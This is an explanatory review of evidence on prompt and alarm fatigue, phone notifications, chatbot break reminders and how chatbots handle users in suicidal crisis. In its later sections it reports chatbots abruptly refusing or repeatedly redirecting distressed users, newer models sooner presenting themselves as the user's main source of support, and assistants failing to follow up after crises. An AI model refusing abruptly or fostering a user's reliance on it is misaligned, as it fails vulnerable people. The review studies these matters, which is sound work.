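All the error rates in the table measure how often a detector disagreed with clinicians who read the same text. The clinicians agreed with one another almost perfectly in the Verily study and 97% of the time in the Ash study. But they were judging only the text, and nobody checked how the writers were doing.

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that we can't reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people can write much the same thing while one is calm and the other is highly agitated. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and some patients whose thoughts seem completely detached from reality may pose no danger to anyone. A better detector could avoid some mistakes, such as confusing fiction with confession, but it can't recover information the user never typed.

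Users may also hide what they mean. One Ash user had a private code in which shapes stood for things like self-harm and colours for the level of risk, with black meaning "intensely thinking of it". The live classifier missed later messages that used only the code. The chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources, presumably because it had access to the user's earlier explanation.

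A chatbot may also lack context simply because a crisis builds slowly. Morrin and colleagues point out that users may sleep less, see fewer people and spend more time with the chatbot while nothing in the text is overtly alarming. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation to the next. On the model that was then ChatGPT's default, they improved safe responses by 39% in tests where suicide or self-harm risk emerged across several conversations. The summaries should help when warning signs are spread across conversations, but not when they never appear in the text.

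Predicting whether someone will harm themselves is harder than detecting distress that is already present, which is what a chatbot's detector does. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predicted suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. The algorithms had a specificity of 91% to 95%, but only 6% to 17% of the people they flagged went on to harm themselves. Spittal and colleagues concluded that this was too inaccurate for screening. If a company judged its chatbot's flags by whether users later came to harm, many more of those flags would look like false alarms.

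People are not reliable judges either. Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians did only slightly better than chance at detecting crises. A chatbot may also have information that nobody else does. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

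## How fast do people tire of prompts on phones and screens?

Some phone prompts lose most of their effect within a few weeks, while others still work after a month or even six months. The ones that keep working are mostly those that get people to open an app. Prompts to get up and move tend to lose their effect quickly, and in one large trial they had no measurable effect even at the start.

Phone prompts resemble chatbot check-ins more closely than hospital alarms do. They reach ordinary people while they are doing something else, nobody has a duty to respond, and ignoring one rarely has serious consequences.

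### Telling fatigue from lost interest

Suppose an app prompts people to take a walk. In the first week they average 300 steps in the half-hour after a prompt, but by the sixth week they average only 150. They may have tired of the prompts or lost interest in walking, or the weather may have worsened.

A micro-randomised trial can separate these explanations because it also records what people do without a prompt. Suppose people took 300 steps in the half-hour after a prompt in the first week and 150 in the sixth. If they took 200 steps in unprompted half-hours in the first week and 100 in the sixth, the prompt raised their steps by half both times, so they are walking less but the prompt works about as well as before. If they instead took 150 steps in the unprompted half-hours of the sixth week, the prompt has stopped working.

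Even then, the answer can depend on whether the effect is measured in relative or absolute terms. In the first case, the prompt's relative effect stayed the same, but it added 100 steps in the first week and only 50 in the sixth. A company that cares about total walking would still see a decline in the prompt's effect.

The result also applies only to the schedule the researchers used. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, point out that a prompt could work well for people who get one every other day and do almost nothing for people who get four a day. A trial with a single schedule can show that people are tiring, but not how much longer they would have kept responding if they had received fewer prompts.

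### Walking suggestions that faded

HeartSteps, a phone app for sedentary adults, suggested either a walk of two to five minutes or a minute or two of movement, such as stretching. For six weeks, 37 people wore a wristband that counted their steps. Five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion, with a 60% chance of sending one. It sent nothing to people who were driving or already walking.

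The designers judged two suggestions a day to be the right number to limit both burden and habituation, according to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020), an earlier paper with the same main title. In practice, people were available about 80% of the time, which works out at about 2.4 suggestions a day.

Averaged over the whole trial, a suggestion raised the number of steps in the next half-hour by about 14%, just short of statistical significance. Qian and colleagues estimated that this effect fell from 66% on the first day to 16% halfway through the trial. The decline was statistically significant, but it could have been a third as fast as estimated or nearly twice as fast.

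These percentages overstate the effect of the suggestions. The researchers analysed steps on a logarithmic scale, on which going from no steps to 20 counts as a huge increase. They also assumed that the effect declined in a straight line. That line reaches zero after about four weeks and implies that, by the last day, suggestions reduced steps by about a fifth. It seems more likely that the straight line is wrong than that the suggestions made people walk less.

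In *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, Yu and Qian (2024) reanalysed the trial using flexible curves and also found the largest effects early, mainly in the first quarter of the study (about ten days). People responded more on weekdays than at weekends, and more if they had just been sitting still. The extra steps began about ten minutes after the notification and tapered off by about 40 minutes.

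The suggestions to stretch or move briefly had a larger effect at first than the walking suggestions, but the effect faded faster. Yu and Qian suspect that people habituated to them particularly quickly, and propose more varied content. Alternatively, people may have kept following them in ways the wristband couldn't count, since stretching your arms takes no steps.

HeartSteps is the clearest evidence in this section that people tire of a prompt, because the comparison with unprompted moments rules out a general loss of interest in walking. It doesn't show whether people stopped noticing the suggestions or still noticed them but had learned that they were seldom worth acting on. The suggestions were never false, as an alarm can be, but many probably arrived when a walk was inconvenient.

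Qian and colleagues describe a second trial in which an algorithm sends fewer suggestions to anyone whose response is weakening, which they hope will stop the decline. Fewer suggestions should help if people are overloaded, but may do less for those who have decided they don't want to walk at three in the afternoon.

### Why students stopped standing up

People can sometimes explain why they stopped responding. In *Understanding Disengagement in AI-based Just-in-Time Mobile Health Interventions*, Lee and Park (2025) studied 54 college students who had all said they wanted to sit less. An app sounded an alarm after 50 minutes of sitting, and students who walked at least 100 steps within ten minutes earned points worth about ten US cents. Each student got about four alarms a day over eight weeks.

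In the first week they completed the walk after 53% of alarms, and in the eighth after 22%. They also opened the app less, from 4.2 times a day to 1.5. In interviews, 30 of the students described several reasons for losing interest:

- The alarms were repetitive and became boring.
- They interrupted students who were concentrating.
- The app sometimes seemed to miscount their activity, so they stopped trusting it.
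- The rewards were too small or unclear to be worth the effort.

The first three closely match desensitization, overload and learned distrust, so one app seems to have produced all three kinds of fatigue.

But the fall from 53% to 22% doesn't measure fatigue as well as the HeartSteps figures do. Every student got every alarm, so we don't know how often they would have got up anyway. If they would have walked 100 steps at 20% of those times without an alarm, then the alarms had almost stopped working by the eighth week, but if the figure was 5%, the alarms still had a useful effect.

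The rate could also have fallen because the alarms worked. A student who learned to get up every 40 minutes during ordinary study would set off alarms only when it is hardest to stand up, such as in lectures, exams and long films. That student would follow a smaller share of alarms despite sitting less than before. Lee and Park mention a related idea, "happy abandonment", in which people leave an app because they have met their goal. They recommend micro-randomised trials for future work.

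Students also differed a great deal. Those with low self-control who were easily bored had the steepest decline, while those with high self-control who were seldom bored partly recovered. This could be a problem for break reminders, because people who find it hard to stop chatting may tire of them fastest.

Repetition didn't always weaken the response. Some students started responding to the alarms again when they came during a natural pause in work, or when the students could see their rewards adding up. Lee and Park compare this to Pavlov's dogs, which responded more strongly to a bell the more reliably food followed it. A prompt that usually leads to something good could become more effective with repetition, although the overall decline suggests that these alarms seldom did.

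### A notification that held up for a month

Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, asks users to keep a diary of their drinks and mood. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) randomised 349 new users at 8 pm every day for 30 days. The app sent the usual reminder on 30% of evenings, one of 30 new messages on another 30%, and nothing on the rest.

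Users opened the app within the hour on about 13% of evenings with a notification and 3.6% of those without. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated a 3.5-fold increase. Some users would have opened the app later anyway. Over the next 24 hours, users opened it on about 35% of days with a notification and 28% of days without, so the gap shrank from nine percentage points to seven.

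The effect of notifications did not clearly fade. The best estimate is that they made users 3.8 times as likely to open the app on the first day and about 3.1 times as likely on the thirtieth. But the trial had fewer than the 1,200 users the researchers wanted for measuring changes over time, and its result is consistent with anything from a halving of the effect to an increase of about 40%. It does rule out the rapid fatigue they had planned for, in which the effect would shrink by about 9% a day.

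Drink Less users also lost interest without showing much sign of fatigue. Within 23 days, 232 of the 349 users had begun a break of at least a week from the app. A comparison with evenings when no notification was sent suggests that they were leaving for other reasons. A company that counted only how many people opened the app after a notification would have seen a sharp fall, and could easily have blamed the notifications.

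However, even if a notification's relative effect holds steady, it adds fewer openings when few people still use the app. If 6% of users would open an app unprompted, a notification that multiplies this by 3.5 adds 15 openings per 100 users. Once only 2% would, the same notification adds five.

Companies may worry that frequent messages drive users away, so Bell and colleagues' comparison of two more groups is useful. Half of the people who got the usual reminder every day had stopped using the app by day 11, and half of those who got no reminders had stopped by day 7. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the groups had only 120 and 97 people. Daily reminders didn't appear to put people off, but they may not have kept them using the app either.

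### Opening an app is not changing a habit

Bell and colleagues couldn't test whether the notifications reduced drinking, because users' diaries were too incomplete. A more recent trial measured both clicks and behaviour, and the results for the two were very different.

*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) studied 287 people with high blood pressure for up to six months. The study's app sent about one notification a day, encouraging either physical activity or food with less salt. The researchers tailored the messages to the weather, the time of day and how mobile each person was.

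The activity notifications raised steps in the next hour by an estimated 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The food notifications didn't increase the number of lower-salt choices people recorded over the next day, but they nearly doubled app use in the next hour and more than doubled searches for low-salt food. These two effects shrank over time but remained statistically significant throughout the six months.

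A company that tracked only clicks would have concluded that the food notifications were a lasting success, and it might have been partly right. In the larger trial, people given the whole programme walked more and ate less salt after six months than people who only monitored their blood pressure, although their blood pressure was no lower. The notifications may have helped by bringing people back to the app. People may also have eaten less salt without recording it, or opened the app less over time because they had learned which foods to buy.

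The failure of the activity notifications is harder to explain, because those in HeartSteps worked at first. Golbus and colleagues found no significant effect even when they let it vary over time. A six-month average alone could have missed an early effect, since the effect in HeartSteps would have averaged only about 4% over six months if it had fallen to zero after four weeks and stayed there. The participants in the Golbus study already took about 7,400 steps a day, so many may have needed prompting less. Among roughly the less active half, notifications raised steps by about 4%.

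### Messages that help only after a bad week

The prompts most like a wellbeing check-in come from a six-month trial with 1,565 American medical interns, who are doctors in their first year of training after medical school. Depression is several times as common among interns as in the general population. NeCamp, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*, randomly assigned each intern every week to get either messages about mood, activity or sleep, or no messages. In weeks with messages, interns got one on about half of the days.

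The effect depended on how the intern had been doing. A week of messages raised average mood by 0.19 points for interns whose mood had averaged 3 the week before, and lowered it by 0.12 for those whose mood had averaged 9. Messages about sleep added about eight minutes a night for interns who had been sleeping five hours and removed about five minutes for those who had been sleeping eight.

These changes are small, and few interns could gain much. According to the researchers' fitted line, messages stop improving mood and start lowering it once mood is above about 6.7. The median weekly mood was 7.3, so messages would be expected to lower mood slightly in more than half of the weeks. They also seem to have lowered it slightly on average, and they had no effect on long-term mental health.

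It isn't clear why a friendly message would make a contented person feel worse. Some may not have been very cheering, such as one telling interns that the average intern's mood drops by 7.5% after the year begins. Even messages that seem harmless, such as those recommending a favourite meal, interrupt a busy day.

The finding matters for chatbots because most users will be fine when a timed check-in arrives. Unnecessary check-ins may do direct harm as well as teaching people to ignore later ones. NeCamp and colleagues suggest sending messages only after a week with an average mood below 7. Their trial doesn't test that rule, but it gives a better reason for it than reducing clutter.

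They found no strong evidence that the effects changed over the six months. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a decline in such a small effect would be hard to see. The interns also got no messages in some weeks and typically only three or four in the others, far fewer than the four alarms a day that Lee and Park's students received.

### When the prompt is a question

NeCamp and colleagues also asked the interns to rate their mood every day, including in the weeks without messages. They used a single question instead of a standard depression questionnaire because they expected more people to skip the longer one. Some interns still stopped answering, and the researchers had to estimate the missing ratings. The researchers never withheld the daily question at random, so the trial can't show whether interns grew tired of it.

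Reminders to answer such questions don't seem to help much. *Engagement With a Remote Symptom-Tracking Platform Among Participants With Major Depressive Disorder* describes a trial of an app for tracking substance use. Users who got an inspirational quote were 5% more likely to report on themselves that day, but the difference could be due to chance. In a mental wellbeing app, messages about the benefits of tracking made users 4% more likely to do it.

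Targeting made a larger difference. In the substance-use app, showing people a chart of their own data made them 2% less likely to report on average, but 36% more likely if they had missed the previous task. As with the interns, the message helped people who had been doing poorly and did little or nothing for the rest.

A question can also work as a break reminder. *StayFocused* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes an app for students who wanted to use their phones less. Each student chose a period to stay off the phone. If they tried to end it early, one version of the app required them to explain why in a text box, another had a chatbot ask the questions and reply to the answers, and a third asked only for confirmation.

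Thirty-six students used the app for three weeks. Those who had to answer questions tended to stay off their phones for longer at a time, but they were no more likely to complete the periods they had planned. Screen time fell in all three groups. In the week after the students stopped using the app, screen time fell further only in the chatbot group, but this could easily be chance in a group of 12.

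The designers worried that students would become desensitized to the questions, so they tried to make the questions less repetitive and limited the length of the conversations. Three weeks is too short to tell whether this worked. Typing an explanation takes more effort than pressing "Keep chatting", and that effort could make people think or make them resent the question sooner.

The content of the question may also matter. Li and colleagues describe an earlier app, MindPhone, that asked people a question when they unlocked their phones. Asking what they planned to do next significantly reduced absent-minded use, but asking why they had picked up the phone did not clearly reduce it. A break reminder that asks "What do you still want to get done here?" might therefore work better than one that only mentions how long the user has been chatting.

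### Does it help to vary the message?

The evidence that varying messages reduces desensitization on phones is weak, though variety is the obvious remedy and a chatbot can easily reword a message.

Drink Less provides the most direct test of whether variety slows fatigue, because the app chose at random between a fixed reminder and one of 30 new messages. There are hints that variety helped, but all the differences between the two kinds of message were well within the margin of error. The fixed reminder increased the chance of opening the app 3.7-fold, compared with 3.4-fold for the new messages. Its effect fell by an estimated 1.1% a day, while that of the new messages fell by 0.3%. The fixed reminder also worked about 11% less well if the user had received a notification the day before, while the new messages worked just as well.

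The new messages also varied little. Each said that some feature of the app "can help you drink less", and all arrived at 8 pm. A user who had stopped caring about the features probably wouldn't find the thirtieth message more interesting than the first.

NeCamp and colleagues sent interns messages that alternated between tips and facts about the intern's own data, and an intern went 16 weeks on average without seeing the same message twice. The effects didn't clearly fade, but no group got repetitive messages for comparison. The effects of HeartSteps's suggestions did fade, even though the app tailored them to things such as the user's location and the day of the week.

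Varying an unwanted message can make it easier to notice without making it useful. New alarms might have helped the students who were bored by identical ones, but those who were interrupted while concentrating would have had just as much reason to ignore an alarm with different wording. Before rewriting a break reminder, a company should find out whether users have stopped reading it or are reading it and deciding to carry on.

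The table compares the trials. "Click" means that the researchers measured only whether people opened or used the app.

| Setting | Dose | Initial effect | Later effect | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps activity suggestions | About 2.4 a day for 6 weeks | 66% more steps on day 1 | 16% more steps halfway through | Behaviour |
| Stand-up alarms for students | About 4 a day for 8 weeks | Students followed 53% in week 1 | Students followed 22% in week 8 | Behaviour, with no unprompted comparison |
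| Drink Less notifications | About 4 a week for 30 days | 3.8 times as likely to open the app on day 1 | About 3.1 times on day 30; change not significant | Click |
| Blood pressure app, activity notifications | About 1 every 2 days for 6 months | No clear effect on steps | No clear effect on steps | Behaviour |
| Blood pressure app, food notifications | About 1 every 2 days for 6 months | App use nearly doubled on average, with the largest effect at the start | Smaller, but still significant | Click; no effect on recorded food choices |
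| Messages to medical interns | 3 or 4 a week, in randomly chosen weeks, for 6 months | Mood up 0.19 after a very low week, down 0.12 after a very good one (average over the trial) | No strong evidence of change | Self-rated mood |
| StayFocused questions | Whenever a student ended a phone-free period, for 3 weeks | Tended to stay off the phone for longer | Further fall in screen time in the chatbot group only; not significant | Behaviour |

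## How have chatbot check-ins and crisis messages worked so far?

Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether break suggestions, or reminders that a chatbot is not human, change how people use chatbots or how they feel. The direct evidence is mostly small studies of related designs, complaints from users, and tests of what chatbots write to people in distress, many of them simulated. Evidence on crisis messages has a similar gap. In their systematic review, *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) call for research on how these responses affect people in the short and long term.

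### Interruptions and questions about mood

The closest experiment to a break reminder studied writing rather than wellbeing. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions made deliberately harder to use. One version rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words, and another blurred each answer unless the user held down four keys at once. All six made the work slower and more demanding, but they also gave people a stronger sense that the text was their own.

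The extra effort tended to help when people spent it on the task and to get in the way when they spent it managing the interface. Clicking "Keep chatting" on ChatGPT's break reminder adds nothing to the user's task, so it seems closer to managing the interface. But Chen and Gero weren't trying to make anyone stop. They rejected a design with long waits for each answer because it could feel punitive, though they thought the waits might suit a product meant to discourage use.

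People who sign up for a chatbot's questions about their mood can be very willing to answer them. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), 60 people were each scheduled for 13 sessions with a chatbot for managing stress. They completed 772 of the 780 sessions and rated their feelings before and after all but three of those. This response rate is far higher than that for most phone prompts, but the participants had chosen to join a study of stress, while someone who is asked about their mood when fixing a spreadsheet has not agreed to such questions.

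A high completion rate can also hide differences in effort. Half of the participants had a chatbot that drew on data from a ring they wore. They completed exactly as many sessions as the other half but wrote significantly less in each. A company that counted only completed check-ins could miss users who still answer but no longer think much about the question.

A wearable device could also trigger the check-in. Dongre, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management*, showed 15 mental health experts an app that starts a conversation when it detects stress. One expert liked "that the chatbot is reaching out to you". But experts also raised concerns about notification fatigue, and suggested capping the number of alerts and detecting when users disengage. Some wanted the chatbot to explain why it was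 asking, for example because the user's heart rate had risen. An explanation might make a false alarm seem more reasonable, but the experts were giving opinions about simulated alerts, and no users took part.

### Do reminders that a chatbot is not human help?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against these reminders in an opinion paper in Trends in Cognitive Sciences in February 2026. As UWM and Higley describe it, the argument combines findings from other studies with untested predictions.

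Their best-supported claim, backed by several studies, is that people become attached to chatbots they know are not human. This is strong evidence against the idea that attached users have simply forgotten they are talking to a chatbot. But it doesn't quite show that reminders fail, because people can know something without having it in mind. Most people who overspend know roughly how much money they have, but seeing their balance at the till might still change what they buy.

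Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because they believe a machine won't judge them, tease them or turn their school or workplace against them, so a reminder that they're talking to a machine might encourage them to confide more. Decades of research show that sharing intimate details makes people feel closer. There is evidence for each step, but not for the whole chain. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the first one. If reminders fail because users already know they're talking to a machine, it isn't clear why hearing it again would make them confide more.

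Their third concern is that a notice could distress people who get comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, one participant felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else. A notice could prompt that thought at a bad moment, though the person might have had it anyway.

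The most serious and most speculative prediction comes from Campos-Castillo, who warns that reminding isolated people that their chatbot companion can't be reached in this reality could lead some of them to consider suicide as a way to join it. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message, but this doesn't show that a reminder caused or worsened it.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how best to word reminders and when to send or pause them, but they don't want to abolish them. They expect reminders to do more harm when a lonely person is looking for comfort than in a less emotional conversation. Reminders sent on a timer appear in both situations.

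New York gives companies some freedom over the wording, so a company that worries about hurting lonely users can leave out the statement that its companion chatbot is "unable to feel human emotion". Campos-Castillo told Higley that the state requires this statement, but the phrase was only in the earlier bill.

Supporters of reminders can accept much of this. Alex Bores, for example, argues for them while assuming that users already know they are talking to AI. *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), a report from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, treats humanlike design as a form of deception. On that view, companies owe users the truth whether or not it changes how attached they feel. This is a good reason for a notice at the start of a conversation, but a weaker reason to repeat it every three hours, which makes sense mainly if the repetition has some effect.

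A trial could test whether it does. Companies can't withhold the notice from users in New York, but they could randomly vary its wording or send some users extra notices, then compare how people feel and how long they stay.

### What users complain about

In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that automatic helpline messages made them angrier and more distressed. The messages appeared even when the user was writing about their own life and not asking for help. The user wanted softer responses, a way to turn the messages off and a way to report mistakes.

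This is good evidence that a crisis message can annoy someone, but it can't show how often that happens, because people who found a helpline number useful, or barely noticed it, have little reason to start a thread about it.

A way to report mistakes seems the most promising of the user's suggestions. It would give the company a rough idea of how often users think the detector is wrong, though people in crisis might also report a correct message as a mistake. An off switch is riskier, because the people most likely to use it often write about suicide, and some of them will be in danger later.

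A message can also annoy a user whom the detector has correctly flagged. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) quotes a reader who credited ChatGPT with saving her life and called it "better than any hotline". A more accurate detector wouldn't help a user who has already tried a helpline and didn't find it useful.

For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about refusals, in which a chatbot declines a request or redirects the conversation. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal when looking for support. Both groups rated the psychological impact of example refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral.

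Users rated the refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, so neither group thought they were very harmful or very helpful overall. Individual ratings varied widely. The examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, most of which described bad experiences, so typical refusals might have scored higher. Participants expected the refusals to have a better impact in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49). If they are right, a user's annoyance in the moment doesn't reliably show whether the message helped. But they were mostly judging other people's experiences, and nobody checked how those people fared later.

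### Can an abrupt refusal cause harm?

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm that might occur when a safety system suddenly cuts off an emotional conversation. Their main example is an anonymous social media post by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted, leaving them distressed and isolated.

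Their explanation relies on an analogy with therapy. A therapist who ends treatment without preparing the client can cause distress and mistrust, especially in people with a history of rejection. Ni and Yang argue that a user who has confided in a chatbot may experience a refusal in a similar way and become less willing to seek help from anyone. The analogy is plausible but imperfect, because a chatbot that refuses one topic is usually still available a minute later, unlike a therapist who has ended treatment.

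Ni and Yang say that this is a concept without an accumulated body of evidence behind it. The near-neutral ratings that Tang and colleagues collected don't rule it out, because a few people could be seriously harmed without changing the average much. A better test would randomly assign people to an abrupt or a gradual response during an emotional but low-risk conversation, then measure their distress and willingness to seek help.

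Ni and Yang also propose a remedy, which is untested too. The chatbot would acknowledge the user's feelings, explain its limits, offer at least two safe options and help plan the next step, rather than cutting the user off. Their table lists ten stages, and people in crisis may not have the patience for all of them. One suggested closing line begins "When you come back, we can keep building", which might be hard to use with minors under Washington's law against prompting users to return for emotional support.

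### What happens when a user declines help?

Chatbots have often responded poorly even to a first mention of suicide. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps and judged more than half the replies unhelpful or risky. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that none of the 29 chatbots tested responded adequately to a growing risk of suicide. According to Scienceline, the researchers rated 15 marginal and 14 inadequate.

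The major chatbots now reliably offer help when a user explicitly mentions suicidal thoughts. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026, each of which began with a statement of suicidal thoughts. All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and they did so in their first reply 99.7% of the time.

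The simulated user then declined, saying things like "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the chatbot recommended help again, the user refused again, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

Claude Opus 5.5 almost never repeated its recommendation after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its recommendation through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. The table shows five of the 17 chatbots. The figures for replies after a refusal exclude replies made after a chatbot has dropped its recommendation.

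| Chatbot | Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Conversations in which it recommended help again after the change of subject | Replies after the change of subject that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 34.0% | 1.6% |
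| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 76.0% | 22.7% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash repeatedly referred the user elsewhere but hardly ever asked whether they were safe. Claude Opus 5.5 did almost the opposite, though it often repeated the referral later. GPT-5.6 Luna did both, even after the user had changed the subject. If the user asked how people told the time before clocks, it would usually also ask whether they were safe.

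That persistence could save a life if the user changed the subject to hide how bad things were. It could also cause fatigue, since someone no longer in danger would get the same question in nearly every reply. Nepal and colleagues don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be.

People who train to help suicidal friends or colleagues learn to find out what is stopping the person from seeking help. Almost all the chatbots neglected this step. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help after a refusal, only 173 (2%) asked about it. If a user says that the last helpline kept them on hold for an hour, the chatbot can respond to that problem instead of repeating its last message, which should also make the new message less tiresome.

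In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. Persistence fell most in OpenAI's models, by about half. Companies may have decided that repeated referrals annoy people, or the change may be a side effect of other training. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

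The simulated user refused in the same words each time and never explained why, so real conversations may go differently. The researchers also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety features that consumer apps may add, such as Claude's crisis banner, which is separate from its replies. Because no people took part, the study can't show which approach gets more people to seek help.

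### Do chatbots ask fewer questions over time?

Users may tire of a chatbot's questions, and the chatbot may also stop asking them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. A language model sorted each user message by the kind of vulnerability it showed and each reply by type, such as advice, a follow-up question or emotional validation. The study then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would explain a system's behaviour, to estimate the probability of each type of reply to each type of message.

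When users described distress, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika tended to ask follow-up questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its users talk to many different characters.

The study measured change over time only for GPT-4.1, which 110 people talked to once a week for four weeks. When users described distress with no outside cause, such as a general feeling of hopelessness, the probability of a follow-up question fell by 8.3 percentage points a week, or about 25 points between the first week and the fourth. When the distress had an outside cause, such as a death or trouble at work, it fell by 6.5 points a week, or about 20 points over the same period.

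When distress had no outside cause, chatbots became more likely to set boundaries, challenge the user or refer them elsewhere, though challenges accounted for very little of the increase. Chu and colleagues cite research by Kaveladze and colleagues in which referral-heavy responses reduced people's motivation to seek help, so replacing questions with referrals may not be an improvement.

Part of the decline may also have a harmless explanation. GPT-4.1 could draw on earlier sessions, so by the fourth week it may already have had much of the information it would otherwise have asked for. A friend who knows about your divorce doesn't ask what happened each time you're upset, but they should still ask how you are. Both kinds of question count as follow-up questions, so we can't tell from the overall decline which kind disappeared.

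In exploratory comparisons, GPT-4.1 also asked fewer questions of users with more depression, anxiety and loneliness when their distress had an outside cause. Replika asked such users more questions when their distress had no outside cause, so the decline isn't inevitable in chatbots. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the study didn't measure whether users wanted more questions or felt better for getting them.

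### Does a chatbot follow up after a crisis?

The days and weeks after a crisis are an obvious time for a check-in. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI assistant with memory would handle this period. Because testing it on people in crisis could be dangerous, they built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 real people. Varying the users' tone and knowledge of health produced 1,584 simulated users and 14,256 simulations.

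Each simulation had 60 sessions. In two-thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. Some users never mentioned it again, while others returned to it one to three times. Language models compared the assistant's advice with guidance developed with mental health professionals. Advice was classed as premature if the assistant pushed long-term plans on a user who still needed calming down, and as lagging if it kept offering immediate coping techniques to a user who was ready to move on.

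The assistant gave premature advice about three times as often in conversations about the crisis as in comparable calm ones. About 21% of its recommendations were premature when users never returned to the crisis, compared with 15% when they did. It gave premature advice most often to users whose recovery had stalled. Lagging advice was most common after an anxiety crisis, when the assistant often kept treating users as if they were still in crisis.

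Many sessions lacked support that the clinicians expected, while only about 2% contained advice that their guidance classed as unproductive.

| Type of crisis | Sessions missing expected support when the user never returned to the crisis | Sessions missing expected support when the user did return to it |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 59% | 31% |
| Self-harm | 61% | 38% |
| Anxiety | 83% | 67% |

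Min and colleagues found that the assistant's most common failures were not checking back with the user and not helping them decide what to do next. It did better when the user raised the subject, which is a problem if the people who most need a check-in are the least likely to ask for one.

These results come from one open-weight model with a memory system built to resemble those in commercial products. The study used language models to simulate the users and do most of the judging. It can therefore show that an assistant with access to the right memories may still fail to use them, but not how often ChatGPT or Claude does so.

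This evidence also can't show that more follow-up would help. Min and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a reason to intervene more by default. A message asking how someone has been since last week's crisis could help prevent a relapse, but it could also remind them of the crisis just as they had managed to stop thinking about it.

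## How far does the comparison with hospital alarms hold?

To conclude from hospitals that chatbot check-ins will suffer alarm fatigue, we need four premises:

1. Users will receive many check-ins.
2. Most of those check-ins will be irrelevant to the people who get them.
3. Irrelevant messages make people respond less.
4. The loss of response will extend to the messages that matter.

Hospitals and chatbots differ most in the number of messages they send, but the most important premise is that fatigue carries over from break suggestions to crisis messages. Fatigue with break suggestions alone would mostly be a nuisance, but if users also began to ignore crisis messages, people could die.

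### Will users receive enough check-ins to tire of them?

A teenager who chats for four hours straight would get one or two notices on a three-hour schedule and about four on Washington's hourly one. The intensive care beds in San Francisco each produced 187 audible alarms a day. A nurse with two patients would therefore hear about 187 in a 12-hour shift, nearly 50 times as many as the teenager would get on the hourly schedule.

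On-screen reminders to clinicians are a closer comparison than alarms, and the gap in frequency is smaller. The typical clinician in the clinics Ancker and colleagues studied got more than 4,000 reminders a year. Someone who chatted for four hours every day and got a check-in each hour would get 1,460 a year, a little over a third as many, but few people chat that much.

Check-ins also compete with everything else on the screen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users who got an average of 26 notifications a day, not counting apps that flood people with them. A few check-ins would add little to that total but could easily go unnoticed.

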